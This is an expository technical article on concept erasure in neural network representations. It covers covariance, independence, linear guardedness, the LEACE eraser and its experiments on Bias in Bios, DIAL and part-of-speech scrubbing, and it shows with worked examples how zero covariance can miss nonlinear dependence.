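# Measuring statistical dependence for concept erasure: mutual information and moment conditions

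## Removing a concept from a representation as a problem of statistical dependence

Concept erasure means editing a neural network's internal vectors so that nobody can recover a chosen attribute from them. The attribute may be the gender of the person a text describes, the dialect of its author, or a word's part of speech. One main use is to keep an attribute from affecting a model's output. For example, a company that screens job applications with a language model may want gender to have no effect on the result. The other main use is to test whether a network relies on an attribute, by removing it and observing how the network's behaviour changes.

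Deciding whether the attribute is gone requires a measure of how strongly the vectors still depend on it. Several measures apply to the same setting, but they imply different criteria for complete erasure.

A neural network turns each input into a vector of numbers $X$, called its *representation*. For example, the language model BERT produces 768 numbers for a short biography. Information about gender is spread across many coordinates rather than held in one, and is mixed with everything else the network computes about the text. The *concept* $Z$ is the attribute to remove, in practice a label that someone attached to each input. With $k$ classes, $Z$ is a one-hot vector, which has $k$ entries, a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. With two classes, $Z$ is (1, 0) for a man and (0, 1) for a woman.

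An *erasure function* $r$ takes $X$ and returns an erased representation $R = r(X)$. It can be as simple as a matrix multiplication or as complicated as another neural network. Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) state explicitly in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* that $r$ has access to $X$ but never to $Z$. This is because the training data has labels, but the function must later work on unlabelled inputs.

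The usual way to check the result is to train a *probe*, a classifier that predicts $Z$ from the vectors. Its accuracy means little unless compared with the accuracy of always guessing the largest class, since a probe that ignores the vectors can score 90% if 90% of the inputs belong to one class. If the probe beats this baseline on fresh data, the concept is still present in the vectors. Otherwise, either the concept is gone or the probe is too weak to find it, and much of the theory is about distinguishing these two cases.

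### Two benchmarks

Most of the experiments use one of two collections of text. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built the first for *Bias in Bios* by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. They kept the 28 most frequent occupations, which left 397,340 biographies, from 118,400 of professors down to 1,406 of rappers. The task is to predict the occupation from the text after the first sentence. In their made-up example, Nancy Lee is described as a registered nurse in the first sentence, and the classifier gets only the rest, which mentions a degree from Lehigh University and years of experience in weight loss surgery and patient support. The gender label comes from the pronouns. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) report in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*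 that 53.7% of the biographies describe men.

Deleting gendered words from the input, without changing the network, does not remove all information about gender. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "mr", then trained classifiers to predict gender on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. A simple word-count model reached 65.5% accuracy and a recurrent neural network 68.2%, where chance is 50%. Some of the remaining information came from words like "husband" and "mother", and so many words correlate with gender that deleting them all is not feasible. Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023), in *TaCo*, report that RoBERTa, a stronger relative of BERT, predicts gender with over 90% accuracy without the explicit indicators. Part of that difference is probably due to the better model, and part may be because De-Arteaga and colleagues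 balanced their sample so that occupation could not serve as a clue.

So researchers edit the representation instead of the text. On the original BERT vectors, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, measured a probe accuracy of 99.4% for gender against a chance level of 53.5%, and 80.0% for occupation. Those are the two numbers an eraser has to pull apart. (Erasure papers use a slightly reduced copy of the data. The split sizes that Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, lists add up to 393,423 biographies, although the printed total is 399,423.)

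The second collection, DIAL, consists of tweets. The concept to erase is "race", which the dataset measures by dialect, either African-American English or Standard American English. Akbari and colleagues use two versions. In DIAL-Sentiment, the eraser should preserve whether the tweet is happy or sad, and in DIAL-Mention, whether it mentions another user. The sentiment version that Saillenfest describes has 175,996 tweets, split equally between the two dialects and between the two moods. Each tweet is represented by a vector of 300 numbers from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis. Before erasure, Saillenfest and Lemberger's probe predicts the dialect correctly 88.0% of the time, against a chance level of 50%, and a classifier predicts the sentiment correctly 75.8% of the time.

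In the biographies, occupation and gender are correlated. For example, only 14.6% of the surgeons in De-Arteaga and colleagues' test data are women. DIAL's builders deliberately balanced its labels. This difference between the two benchmarks greatly affects what erasure can achieve.

### Covariance and independence

The *expectation* of a quantity is its average over the whole population, written $\mathbb{E}$. The *covariance* of two quantities measures whether they rise and fall together. For coordinate $i$ of the representation and entry $j$ of the label,

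$$\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, Z_j) = \mathbb{E}[R_i Z_j] - \mathbb{E}[R_i]\,\mathbb{E}[Z_j].$$

Because $Z_j$ is always 0 or 1, its covariance with $R_i$ equals the share of examples in class $j$ multiplied by the difference between the average of $R_i$ within class $j$ and its overall average. Suppose a coordinate averages 2 for the men in Bias in Bios and 1 for the women. The overall average is 0.537 × 2 + 0.463 × 1 = 1.537, and the covariance with the "male" entry is 0.537 × (2 − 1.537), or about 0.25. If men and women had the same average, the covariance would be zero.

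*Independence* is a stronger demand. $R$ and $Z$ are independent when the whole distribution of $R$, and not merely its average, is the same for every value of $Z$:

$$P(R \in B \mid Z = z) = P(R \in B) \quad \text{for every class } z \text{ and every region } B.$$

If $R$ and $Z$ are independent, someone who sees $R$ learns nothing about $Z$ beyond what they knew from the class proportions. Independence implies zero covariance, but the converse fails because two groups can have equal averages and very different spreads. Akbari and colleagues therefore describe erasure in general as minimising statistical dependence, with covariance as the linear case.

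### The argument for independence, and its weak points

Why should a statistical property of $R$ settle anything about what a network does with it? Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, give the reasoning in a few lines. Spelled out, it goes:

1. A model that uses $Z$ has outputs that depend statistically on $Z$.
2. Outputs that a model computes from $R$ alone carry no more information about $Z$ than $R$ does.
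3. So if $R$ is independent of $Z$, the outputs are too, and the model cannot be using $Z$.

Step 2 is the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. If $Z$ can reach the output $\hat{Y}$ only by way of $R$, then $I(\hat{Y}; Z) \le I(R; Z)$. Here $I$ is mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from seeing the other, which is zero exactly when the two are independent. When $R$ is fully independent of $Z$, the result doesn't even need information theory. Let the model be a function $g$, so that $\hat{Y} = g(R)$. For any set $A$ of outputs, let $B$ be the set of vectors that $g$ sends into $A$. Then

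$$P(\hat{Y} \in A \mid Z = z) = P(R \in B \mid Z = z) = P(R \in B).$$

The first equality follows from the definition of $B$ and the second from the definition of independence, so the result does not depend on the class $z$. It holds for any $g$, whether a linear function or a hundred-layer network that an adversary trained to predict $Z$. Weaker conditions do not cover every $g$. Linear guardedness, for example, only ensures that *linear* predictors of $Z$ fail.

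The theorem itself is safe. The doubtful part is how well the steps fit real networks, real labels and claims about causes.

Belrose and colleagues justify step 1 by saying that causal dependence is a special kind of statistical dependence, which is nearly always true but has exceptions. Suppose the two classes are coded as 0 and 1, and a fair coin is tossed for each input, with $R$ equal to $Z$ on heads and $1 - Z$ on tails. Changing $Z$ flips $R$ for every input, so $R$ causally depends on $Z$. Yet $R$ equals 1 for half of each class, so the two are statistically independent. A trained network is unlikely to produce such an exact cancellation, but the example shows that independence only means both groups get the same distribution of outputs, not that a particular woman would have got the same output had she been a man.

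Step 2 requires that $R$ be the only route from $Z$ to the output. The standard Bias in Bios experiment meets this requirement because a frozen BERT supplies one vector per biography, the researcher erases gender from it, and a separate classifier receives only that vector. The requirement usually fails inside a running language model, which has a vector for every word position at every layer and mixes information between positions at each layer. If someone erases gender from the vector at "nurse", the vector at "she" still carries it, and the next layer can copy it back. Belrose and colleagues therefore erase at every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fit an eraser for the first layer, apply it, pass the edited vectors to the next layer, and fit the next eraser to that layer's output. They fit the erasers in sequence because each edit changes the distribution of the vectors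 in later layers, so erasers fitted to the unedited network may fail to remove the concept.

Even cleaning every vector separately may not be enough. In the coin example, if $R$ sits at one position and the record of the coin toss at another, each is independent of $Z$, but together they determine $Z$ exactly. Everything the rest of the network receives, taken jointly, must be independent of $Z$.

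The condition in Step 3 is sufficient but not necessary. A classifier that puts zero weight on every gender-related direction ignores gender even when its input encodes it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives a toy example in which meeting the condition destroys the whole representation. A language model has a two-dimensional representation, with one axis encoding whether the next verb is singular or plural and the other encoding which verb it is. Suppose the next verb is "go" 70% of the time, always in the singular ("goes"), and "walk" 30% of the time, always in the plural. After the singular–plural axis is deleted, the verb still determines the number, so the mutual information between the representation and number stays at its original value of 0.88 bits. Reducing it to zero requires deleting the other axis too, which leaves nothing of the representation.

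Guerner and colleagues conclude that zero mutual information is the wrong definition of successful erasure, and they propose measuring information under an artificial distribution in which the two axes vary independently. They are right if the goal is to find where in the vector a network stores grammatical number, because the verb axis only correlates with number. But if the goal is to stop someone inferring gender from a shared file of vectors, correlated features must be removed too, because they can reveal gender just as well as the feature that encodes it.

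Correlation also means that a model's outputs can depend on $Z$ even if the model did not use $Z$. Jourdan and colleagues found that occupation alone predicts gender with at least 62% accuracy in the biographies, so a perfect occupation classifier would have gender-dependent outputs even if it used only job duties. Showing that a model uses $Z$ requires an intervention. De-Arteaga and colleagues intervened on the text by removing first names and swapping gendered words such as "he" and "she". The predicted occupation changed for 5.5% of biographies with word counts, 12.2% with averaged word vectors and 4.6% with the recurrent network. This is evidence that the classifiers respond to the gendered words. But as De-Arteaga and colleagues note, it doesn't show what the classifiers would predict if the person were of the other gender, since much else in the biography would also differ.

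All of this concerns $Z$, and $Z$ is only a label. In Bias in Bios it is a pronoun in a text that the subject may not have written, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that a binary label leaves some people out altogether. In DIAL a Black author who tweets in Standard American English counts as the other class. How much harm this does depends on the kind of error. Let $P_1$ and $P_0$ be the distributions of $R$ in the two true groups, and let $a$ and $b$ be the shares of the first group among inputs with label 1 and label 0. If the labelling mistakes are random, in the sense of having nothing to do with $R$ within each true group, then independence from the label means

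$$aP_1 + (1-a)P_0 = bP_1 + (1-b)P_0, \quad\text{so}\quad (a-b)(P_1 - P_0) = 0.$$

If the label is at all informative, $a$ and $b$ differ, so $P_1 = P_0$. Erasing a noisy label would then erase the true concept too. In DIAL, however, the mistakes are not random, because they depend on how the author writes, which the vectors encode. Independence from the dialect label therefore guarantees little about race.

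### The constant solution

Even if none of these objections applies and independence is the right target, a constant representation achieves it. Let $r(x) = k$ for every input, with $k$ some fixed vector. $R$ then has the same distribution in every class, so its covariance and mutual information with the concept are both zero, and no probe can predict the concept better than a constant guess. But an occupation classifier can also do no better than answer "professor" for everybody, which is right 30% of the time. Random vectors drawn independently of $X$ satisfy the criterion equally well. Saillenfest notes that infinitely many functions satisfy it, including these collapsed ones, so independence alone cannot identify a good eraser.

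The help is a second term for *utility*, meaning what $R$ keeps of the original. Chowdhury and colleagues state the combined problem as

$$\max_{r} \; I(R; X) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(R; Z) \le \varepsilon, \qquad R = r(X).$$

The goal is to find, among all functions of the representation that leave at most $\varepsilon$ of information about the concept, the one that keeps the most information about the original vector. A constant $R$ meets the constraint but scores zero on the objective, so any function that meets the constraint and keeps some information about the vector is better. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ requires perfect erasure, and the best achievable utility then has a known upper bound. A positive $\varepsilon$ allows some leakage in exchange for utility, which Chowdhury and colleagues think is reasonable for fairness, where complete removal may not be necessary.

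Measuring utility as information about $X$ suits someone who releases vectors without knowing how others will use them. Other choices are possible for both terms. Belrose and colleagues require zero covariance with $Z$ and minimise the average squared distance between $R$ and $X$. Saillenfest and Lemberger restrict $r$ to orthogonal projections, which map the space onto a subspace of chosen dimension and preserve distances within it, partly to rule out constant maps. Akbari and colleagues reward dependence of $R$ on the original vector and on task labels where they exist.

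How much the two terms conflict depends on the data. In Bias in Bios, no function can fully satisfy both if utility means occupation accuracy, because an $R$ that revealed every occupation would also reveal something about gender. In DIAL, the labels create no such conflict if all four combinations of dialect and mood are equally common. The vectors might still create one if DeepMoji has mixed dialect and mood in a way that no practical $r$ can separate.

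## What zero correlation guarantees and what it misses

Zero covariance is the easiest of these criteria to meet. A formula achieves it exactly on the data at hand, without a search or training a neural network. But it prevents only linear predictors from recovering the concept, and only when they are scored in certain ways.

### Guardedness

To make "no probe can find the concept" precise, one has to choose which predictors to consider and how to score them. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be a family of predictors that includes all constants. Let $L$ be a *loss*, a number that measures how bad a prediction $f(R)$ is when the true label is $Z$. Then $R$ *guards* $Z$ against $\mathcal{V}$ if no predictor in the family has a lower expected loss than the best constant:

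$$\inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}[L(f(R), Z)] = \inf_{b} \mathbb{E}[L(b, Z)].$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every function and $L$ is cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises, this condition is equivalent to independence. *Linear guardedness* restricts $\mathcal{V}$ to functions $f(R) = AR + b$, where $A$ is a weight matrix and $b$ is a fixed vector, and requires the equality for every loss that is convex in the prediction. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy are convex, but a classifier's error rate is not.

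In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues prove that the following are the same condition when $Z$ is one-hot and every class has positive probability:

1. Every coordinate of $R$ has zero covariance with every entry of $Z$.
2. Every class has the same mean vector.
3. $R$ linearly guards $Z$.

**Covariance and means.** Since $\mathbb{E}[R_i Z_j] = P(Z=j)\,\mathbb{E}[R_i \mid Z=j]$, the covariance takes the form described earlier:

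$$\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, Z_j) = P(Z=j)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[R_i \mid Z=j] - \mathbb{E}[R_i]\big).$$

The first factor is positive, so the covariance is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean.

**From equal means to guardedness.** Take any linear predictor and any convex loss, and split the expected loss by class. Jensen's inequality states that the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. So

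$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[L(AR+b, Z)] &= \sum_j P(Z=j)\,\mathbb{E}[L(AR+b, j) \mid Z=j] \\
&\ge \sum_j P(Z=j)\,L(A\,\mathbb{E}[R \mid Z=j]+b,\; j) \\
&= \sum_j P(Z=j)\,L(A\,\mathbb{E}[R]+b,\; j).
\end{aligned}$$

The last step uses the equal means. The final expression is the loss of a predictor that always outputs the constant $A\,\mathbb{E}[R]+b$, so for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

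**From guardedness to equal means.** Here it is enough to find one convex loss for which unequal means help, and cross-entropy is one. The best constant under cross-entropy outputs the class proportions. Start from that constant, with $A = 0$, and let $A_{ji}$ be the weight of coordinate $i$ in the score for class $j$. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to this weight is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(P(Z=j) - Z_j)\,R_i\big] = -\mathrm{Cov}(R_i, Z_j).$$

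If any covariance between $R$ and $Z$ is nonzero, a small step in the corresponding weight lowers the loss below that of the best constant predictor, so $R$ does not guard $Z$.

Linear guardedness can therefore be checked by comparing class means, without training a probe. Belrose and colleagues give another equivalent condition: every linear function of $R$ has the same average output in every class. If an employer ranks applicants by a linear score on vectors guarded for gender, men and women get the same average score. Their scores may still have different spreads, so the top few percent could be mostly men.

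### The LEACE formula

Suppose the eraser is affine, $r(x) = Mx + c$. Covariance is linear, so $\mathrm{Cov}(MX + c, Z) = M\Sigma_{XZ}$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is the cross-covariance matrix of $X$ and $Z$. The eraser achieves linear guardedness exactly when $M$ sends every column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ to zero. The entries of $Z$ always add up to 1, so these columns add up to zero. With $k$ classes, they therefore span at most $k-1$ directions. For a binary gender label, they span at most one direction in BERT's 768-dimensional representation space.

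Many matrices do this, including $M = 0$. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the affine eraser with the smallest mean squared distance between $r(X)$ and $X$:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+}\,\Pi\,W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X]).$$

Reading from right to left, the formula does the following:

- It subtracts the mean and multiplies by $W = (\Sigma_{XX}^{1/2})^{+}$. This *whitens* the data, so that the coordinates become uncorrelated and each has variance 1. ($\Sigma_{XX}$ is the covariance matrix of $X$, and the plus sign denotes the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse when one exists.)
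- It projects orthogonally, by $\Pi$, onto the span of the columns of $W\Sigma_{XZ}$. These are the whitened directions that correlate with the concept.
- It undoes the whitening with $W^{+}$ and subtracts the result from $x$.

The guardedness condition fixes which directions go to zero but leaves open where the points land. LEACE uses that freedom, so its projection is generally *oblique*, meaning that points move at a slant. In effect, it replaces each coordinate with the best linear estimate of that coordinate from the parts of $X$ that do not correlate with $Z$. Earlier methods were instead based on the assumption that the smallest edit must be an orthogonal projection, which moves each point straight to the nearest point of a subspace.

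A two-dimensional example from the appendix of *LEACE* makes the difference concrete. Let $X_1$ and $Z$ be independent fair signs, each +1 or −1, and let $X_2 = X_1 + Z$. Then

$$\Sigma_{XX} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_{XZ} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

With only one column $s = \Sigma_{XZ}$, the matrix in the LEACE formula simplifies to

$$M = I - \frac{s\,s^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}}{s^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}s} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

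The orthogonal projection sets the second coordinate to zero. LEACE sets it to $X_1$, which is the best guess at $X_2$ for someone who doesn't know $Z$.

| Original $X$ | $Z$ | After orthogonal projection | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | +1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

Both methods make the two classes indistinguishable. The orthogonal projection moves the four points by squared distances of 4, 0, 0 and 4, an average of 2, while LEACE moves every point by a squared distance of 1.

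Oblique projections can lengthen vectors. When Belrose and colleagues first applied LEACE at every layer of a language model, the vectors at certain layers of some models grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by blending LEACE with an orthogonal projection whenever LEACE would increase the total variance. The blend still makes $\Sigma_{XZ}$ zero because both projections do.

The minimum lengthening depends on how close the concept's direction is to a direction worth keeping. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) prove that a linear map that preserves one direction exactly and deletes another must lengthen some vector by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\rho$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The factor is 2.3 for $\rho = 0.9$ and 7.1 for $\rho = 0.99$. If the two features lie on the same axis, no linear map can separate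 them. Samanta et al. tested this case in 30 small autoencoders (networks that compress their input and reconstruct it) with two features pointing in opposite directions. After LEACE was applied, the output for the target feature detected the feature's presence no better than chance, but the mean squared error in reconstructing the other feature rose from 0.020 to 0.044.

### Experiments with LEACE

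Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's last layer on the biographies, and logistic regression trained to recover it did no better than chance. Two earlier methods did worse. INLP (Iterative Nullspace Projection), which repeatedly trains a linear classifier and deletes the direction the classifier uses, did not reach chance with a small edit. RLACE, which trains a projection against a classifier that tries to recover the concept, came close to chance but took about a hundred times as long as Belrose and colleagues' method.

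Occupation accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. To measure bias, Belrose and colleagues compared the shares of men and women in each occupation whom the classifier identified correctly, and took the root mean square of this gap over all occupations. The gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they refitted the occupation classifier on the erased vectors, accuracy recovered slightly to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. So most of the removed bias came back, although the vectors were still linearly guarded.

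The more ambitious experiment, from 2023, tested whether language models rely on parts of speech such as noun and verb. It used concept scrubbing, which applies LEACE in sequence at every layer. Belrose and colleagues fitted the erasers on about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which a standard language-processing program had tagged by part of speech, and evaluated on another 4.2 million. They compared LEACE with deleting as many random directions as there are directions encoding the concept, and with SAL (Spectral Attribute Removal), which also achieves linear guardedness but by an orthogonal projection. The table gives the models' loss at predicting text, in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss of a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token and ignores context.

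| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
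| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information, and that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate this reliance. The direction of the effect is convincing, but its size is harder to interpret because three of the four Pythia models did worse after LEACE than the frequency predictor. Removing only part-of-speech information should still leave a model able to use word frequency, so some of the decline in performance probably comes from general damage. The random control doesn't rule this out, because a few random directions probably carry much less of the vectors' variance than the directions that distinguish nouns from verbs.

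Later tests on smaller models support the basic finding. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, erased 45 fine-grained part-of-speech classes from BERT and measured how often it still output the right word. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 71.0% with LEACE, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 94.0%. With 12 coarse classes, accuracy fell only to 90.2%. When they added the correct labels back to the edited vectors, accuracy rose to about 97%, which suggests that the missing labels caused most of the loss. INLP failed the comparison with random directions, because its 765 projections for the 45 classes cut accuracy to 14.6%, while 765 random projections cut it further, to 4.9%. Adding the labels back raised accuracy to 92%, a less complete recovery than with LEACE.

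Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, applied concept scrubbing to small translation and parsing networks trained from scratch. They first isolated a part of each network that handled one unfamiliar sentence pattern with over 91% accuracy. They then removed all information about either phrase boundaries or grammatical relations between words, and accuracy dropped to almost zero in three of the four cases. The exception was removing grammatical relations from the translation network, and they concluded that this network partly relied on a shortcut that needs no syntax.

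There is also new evidence that erasing a concept from one layer isn't enough. Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, erased a galaxy's spatial extent from one layer of a network that estimates distances to galaxies, but a linear probe could read it again one layer later. Erased information can also return if the network is still training. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) points out that an encoder can learn to move private information into directions that a fixed LEACE projection doesn't cover. Its method therefore refits the projection every five epochs (passes through the training data).

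### Dependence that covariance does not detect

Two small examples show how completely zero covariance can fail.

**(a) Equal means, different spreads.** Let $Z$ be a fair coin flip. When $Z = 1$, $R$ is 0. When $Z = 0$, $R$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both classes have mean 0, so the covariance is zero and $R$ linearly guards $Z$. A probe that computes $R^2$ can still predict $Z$ perfectly, because $R^2$ is 0 when $Z = 1$ and 1 when $Z = 0$.

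**(b) Information in the combination.** Let $R = (R_1, R_2)$, where the coordinates are independent and each is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let $Z = 1$ if they agree and 0 if they differ. Each coordinate is +1 half the time in either class, so the class means are equal and each coordinate has zero covariance with $Z$. But the product $R_1R_2$ determines $Z$. Each coordinate alone is independent of $Z$, so even a nonlinear probe would do no better than chance if it used only one coordinate at a time.

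In both cases $\Sigma_{XZ}$ is already zero before any editing, so LEACE would return the data unchanged. Comparing the classes' variances and covariances, as well as their means, would reveal the dependence in both. But (b) extends to any number of signs. If $Z$ records whether the number of −1s among $n$ independent fair signs is even or odd, then $Z$ is independent of any $n-1$ of the signs together but determined by all $n$. Belrose and colleagues suggest that a representation could in principle encode a concept cryptographically. They conjecture that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

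Linear classifiers can also beat chance on these examples without contradicting the theorem, because accuracy is not a convex loss. In (a), predict $Z = 0$ whenever $R > 1/2$ and $Z = 1$ otherwise. The rule is wrong only when $R = -1$, so it is right 75% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In (b), predicting agreement only when $R_1 + R_2 > 1$ also gives 75%. A direct search for the most accurate threshold would find these rules, but logistic regression minimises cross-entropy, which is convex, so it learns zero weights on this data.

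Equal class means also don't guarantee chance-level results on ranking measures. The usual ranking measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting half. Suppose one class always has $R = 0$, and the other has $R = 1$ two thirds of the time and $R = -2$ one third of the time. Both means are zero, but the second class scores higher in two thirds of comparisons. He, Li and colleagues (2026) make this point about AUROC in general in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, and add that the guarantee covers only the data used to fit the eraser. Class means on new data will differ slightly, which may be why Dobrzeniecka and colleagues' probe scored 16.3% after LEACE, a little above the 13.2% share of the largest of the 45 classes.

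### Equal overall, unequal within each occupation

He and colleagues also identify a leak that a purely linear predictor can use. Let $Y$ be the task label, say nurse or surgeon, and suppose that men and women in the same occupation have the same mean vector, $m_1$ for nurses and $m_0$ for surgeons. Then the overall difference between women and men is

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{woman}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{man}] = \big(P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{woman}) - P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{man})\big)\,(m_1 - m_0).$$

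If a larger share of women than men are nurses, the first factor isn't zero. The overall means can then be equal only if $m_1 = m_0$, in which case a linear classifier can no longer separate nurses from surgeons. So whenever the task and the concept are correlated, achieving linear guardedness means that either the eraser destroys the linear information about occupation, or the mean vectors of men and women differ within at least one occupation.

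In practice, LEACE usually produces the second outcome. He and colleagues tested four image models on 85 pairs of facial attributes. In all four models, the sensitive attribute was still detectable after LEACE among images with the same task label. On chest X-rays, the task was to diagnose a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. An attack that used only the erased vectors did worse than guessing from the diagnosis alone, so the erasure would have passed a standard audit. But the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

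This probably also explains part of the gender gap that reappeared in the biographies, since that gap compares men and women within an occupation and LEACE equalises only their overall means. He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalises the means within each task label instead. This version recovered most of the linear task performance that ordinary LEACE lost on the X-rays. But it lets a recipient infer the attribute from the task label, so it suits only cases where that inference is acceptable.

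### When zero covariance is enough

Zero covariance does imply independence in some special cases. One is two binary variables. Let $R$ and $Z$ each be 0 or 1. Then $\mathbb{E}[RZ]$ is the probability that both are 1, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(R, Z) = P(R=1, Z=1) - P(R=1)\,P(Z=1).$$

If this is zero, the probability of (1, 1) is the product of the separate probabilities. Subtraction gives the same result for the other three combinations, for example $P(R=1, Z=0) = P(R=1) - P(R=1)P(Z=1) = P(R=1)P(Z=0)$. The argument requires a single binary $R$, so it fails in example (b), where $R$ has two binary coordinates.

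The other standard case is variables that are *jointly Gaussian*, meaning that every linear combination of them follows a bell curve. Their means and covariances fix the whole distribution, so $R$ and $Z$ are independent if all covariances between them are zero. Each variable being Gaussian on its own isn't enough. If $R$ is a standard Gaussian and $Z$ is $R$ multiplied by an independent random sign, both are Gaussian and their covariance is zero, but they are dependent because $|Z|$ always equals $|R|$.

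A class label is never Gaussian, so the Gaussian case applies only to continuous concepts such as age. The LEACE formula still works for continuous $Z$, but it protects only against linear regression with squared error. For class labels, the closest equivalent is that $R$ is Gaussian within each class, with the same covariance matrix in every class. If the class means are then equal, the class distributions are identical. Nothing in the training of a network like BERT would make its vectors Gaussian within each class with equal covariances.

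### Classifiers trained on guarded vectors

Many applications use the erased vectors only as input to a linear classifier for another task. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, show that the classifier's predictions can still depend on the concept, although for some binary classifiers they cannot.

Their predictors are *log-linear models*, which compute a linear score for each class and convert the scores to probabilities with softmax (exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials). With two classes, this is logistic regression. The usable information about $Z$ in a representation is the most that such models can lower the cross-entropy below that of the best constant prediction. The representation is $\varepsilon$-guarded if this amount is less than $\varepsilon$.

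**Binary classifiers.** Let $\hat{Y}$ be the label that a two-class linear classifier predicts from $R$. By the theorem, if $R$ is $\varepsilon$-guarded against a restricted family of log-linear models, whose probabilities are rounded to $\delta$ or $1-\delta$, then so is $\hat{Y}$. This holds because $\hat{Y}$ takes only two values, so a second classifier that predicts $Z$ from it can only copy it, flip it or ignore it. In each case the result is a threshold on a linear function of $R$, which the family already contains.

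The rounding restricts when the theorem applies. In example (a), $R$ guards $Z$ perfectly against ordinary logistic regression, but a binary classifier that outputs 1 when $R > 1/2$ does so for half of the class $Z = 0$ and never for $Z = 1$. Its output carries 0.31 of the 1 bit of information in $Z$. The theorem doesn't cover this case because a rounded model can use the same threshold, so $R$ isn't guarded against the rounded family.

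A second result uses accuracy directly and is easier to apply. Suppose the two classes of $Z$ are equally common and no linear classifier predicts $Z$ with accuracy above $1/2 + \varepsilon$. Let a binary linear classifier output 1 for a share $p_1$ of one class and $p_0$ of the other. Its output, flipped if $p_1 < p_0$, predicts $Z$ with accuracy $1/2 + |p_1 - p_0|/2$, so $|p_1 - p_0| \le 2\varepsilon$. (Ravfogel and colleagues state the bound as $4\varepsilon$ because they add up the differences for both outputs.) For example, if the best linear classifier predicts gender 2 percentage points above chance, a linear hiring classifier's acceptance rates for men and women can differ by at most 4 points.

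A bound on usable information doesn't bound accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues describe a model that always assigns slightly more than half the probability to the correct label. If it assigns 51% on balanced data, it is always right but extracts only 0.03 bits. This can only happen in a family that limits how confident its models are, such as the rounded one. If an ordinary log-linear model were always right, scaling up its weights would bring its loss close to zero.

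**Classifiers with more classes.** Example (b) breaks the guarantee for a four-class log-linear model with weight vectors $\alpha(1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,1)$, $\alpha(-1,-1)$ and $\alpha(1,-1)$. For the input (1, 1), the four scores are $2\alpha$, 0, $-2\alpha$ and 0. With $\alpha = 3$, the first class gets a probability of 99.5%, and each of the other three inputs likewise gets its own class. The predicted class therefore identifies the quadrant. The signs agree in the first and third quadrants, so a linear classifier that sees only the predicted class recovers $Z$ without error.

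Each of the four scores is a linear function of $R$ and has zero covariance with $Z$. The leak comes from the softmax, or from picking the largest score, since both are nonlinear. $R$ already contained the full bit about $Z$, and the classifier only converts it into a form that a linear model can use. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the example to any data where flat boundaries through the origin divide the space into regions in which $Z$ is constant.

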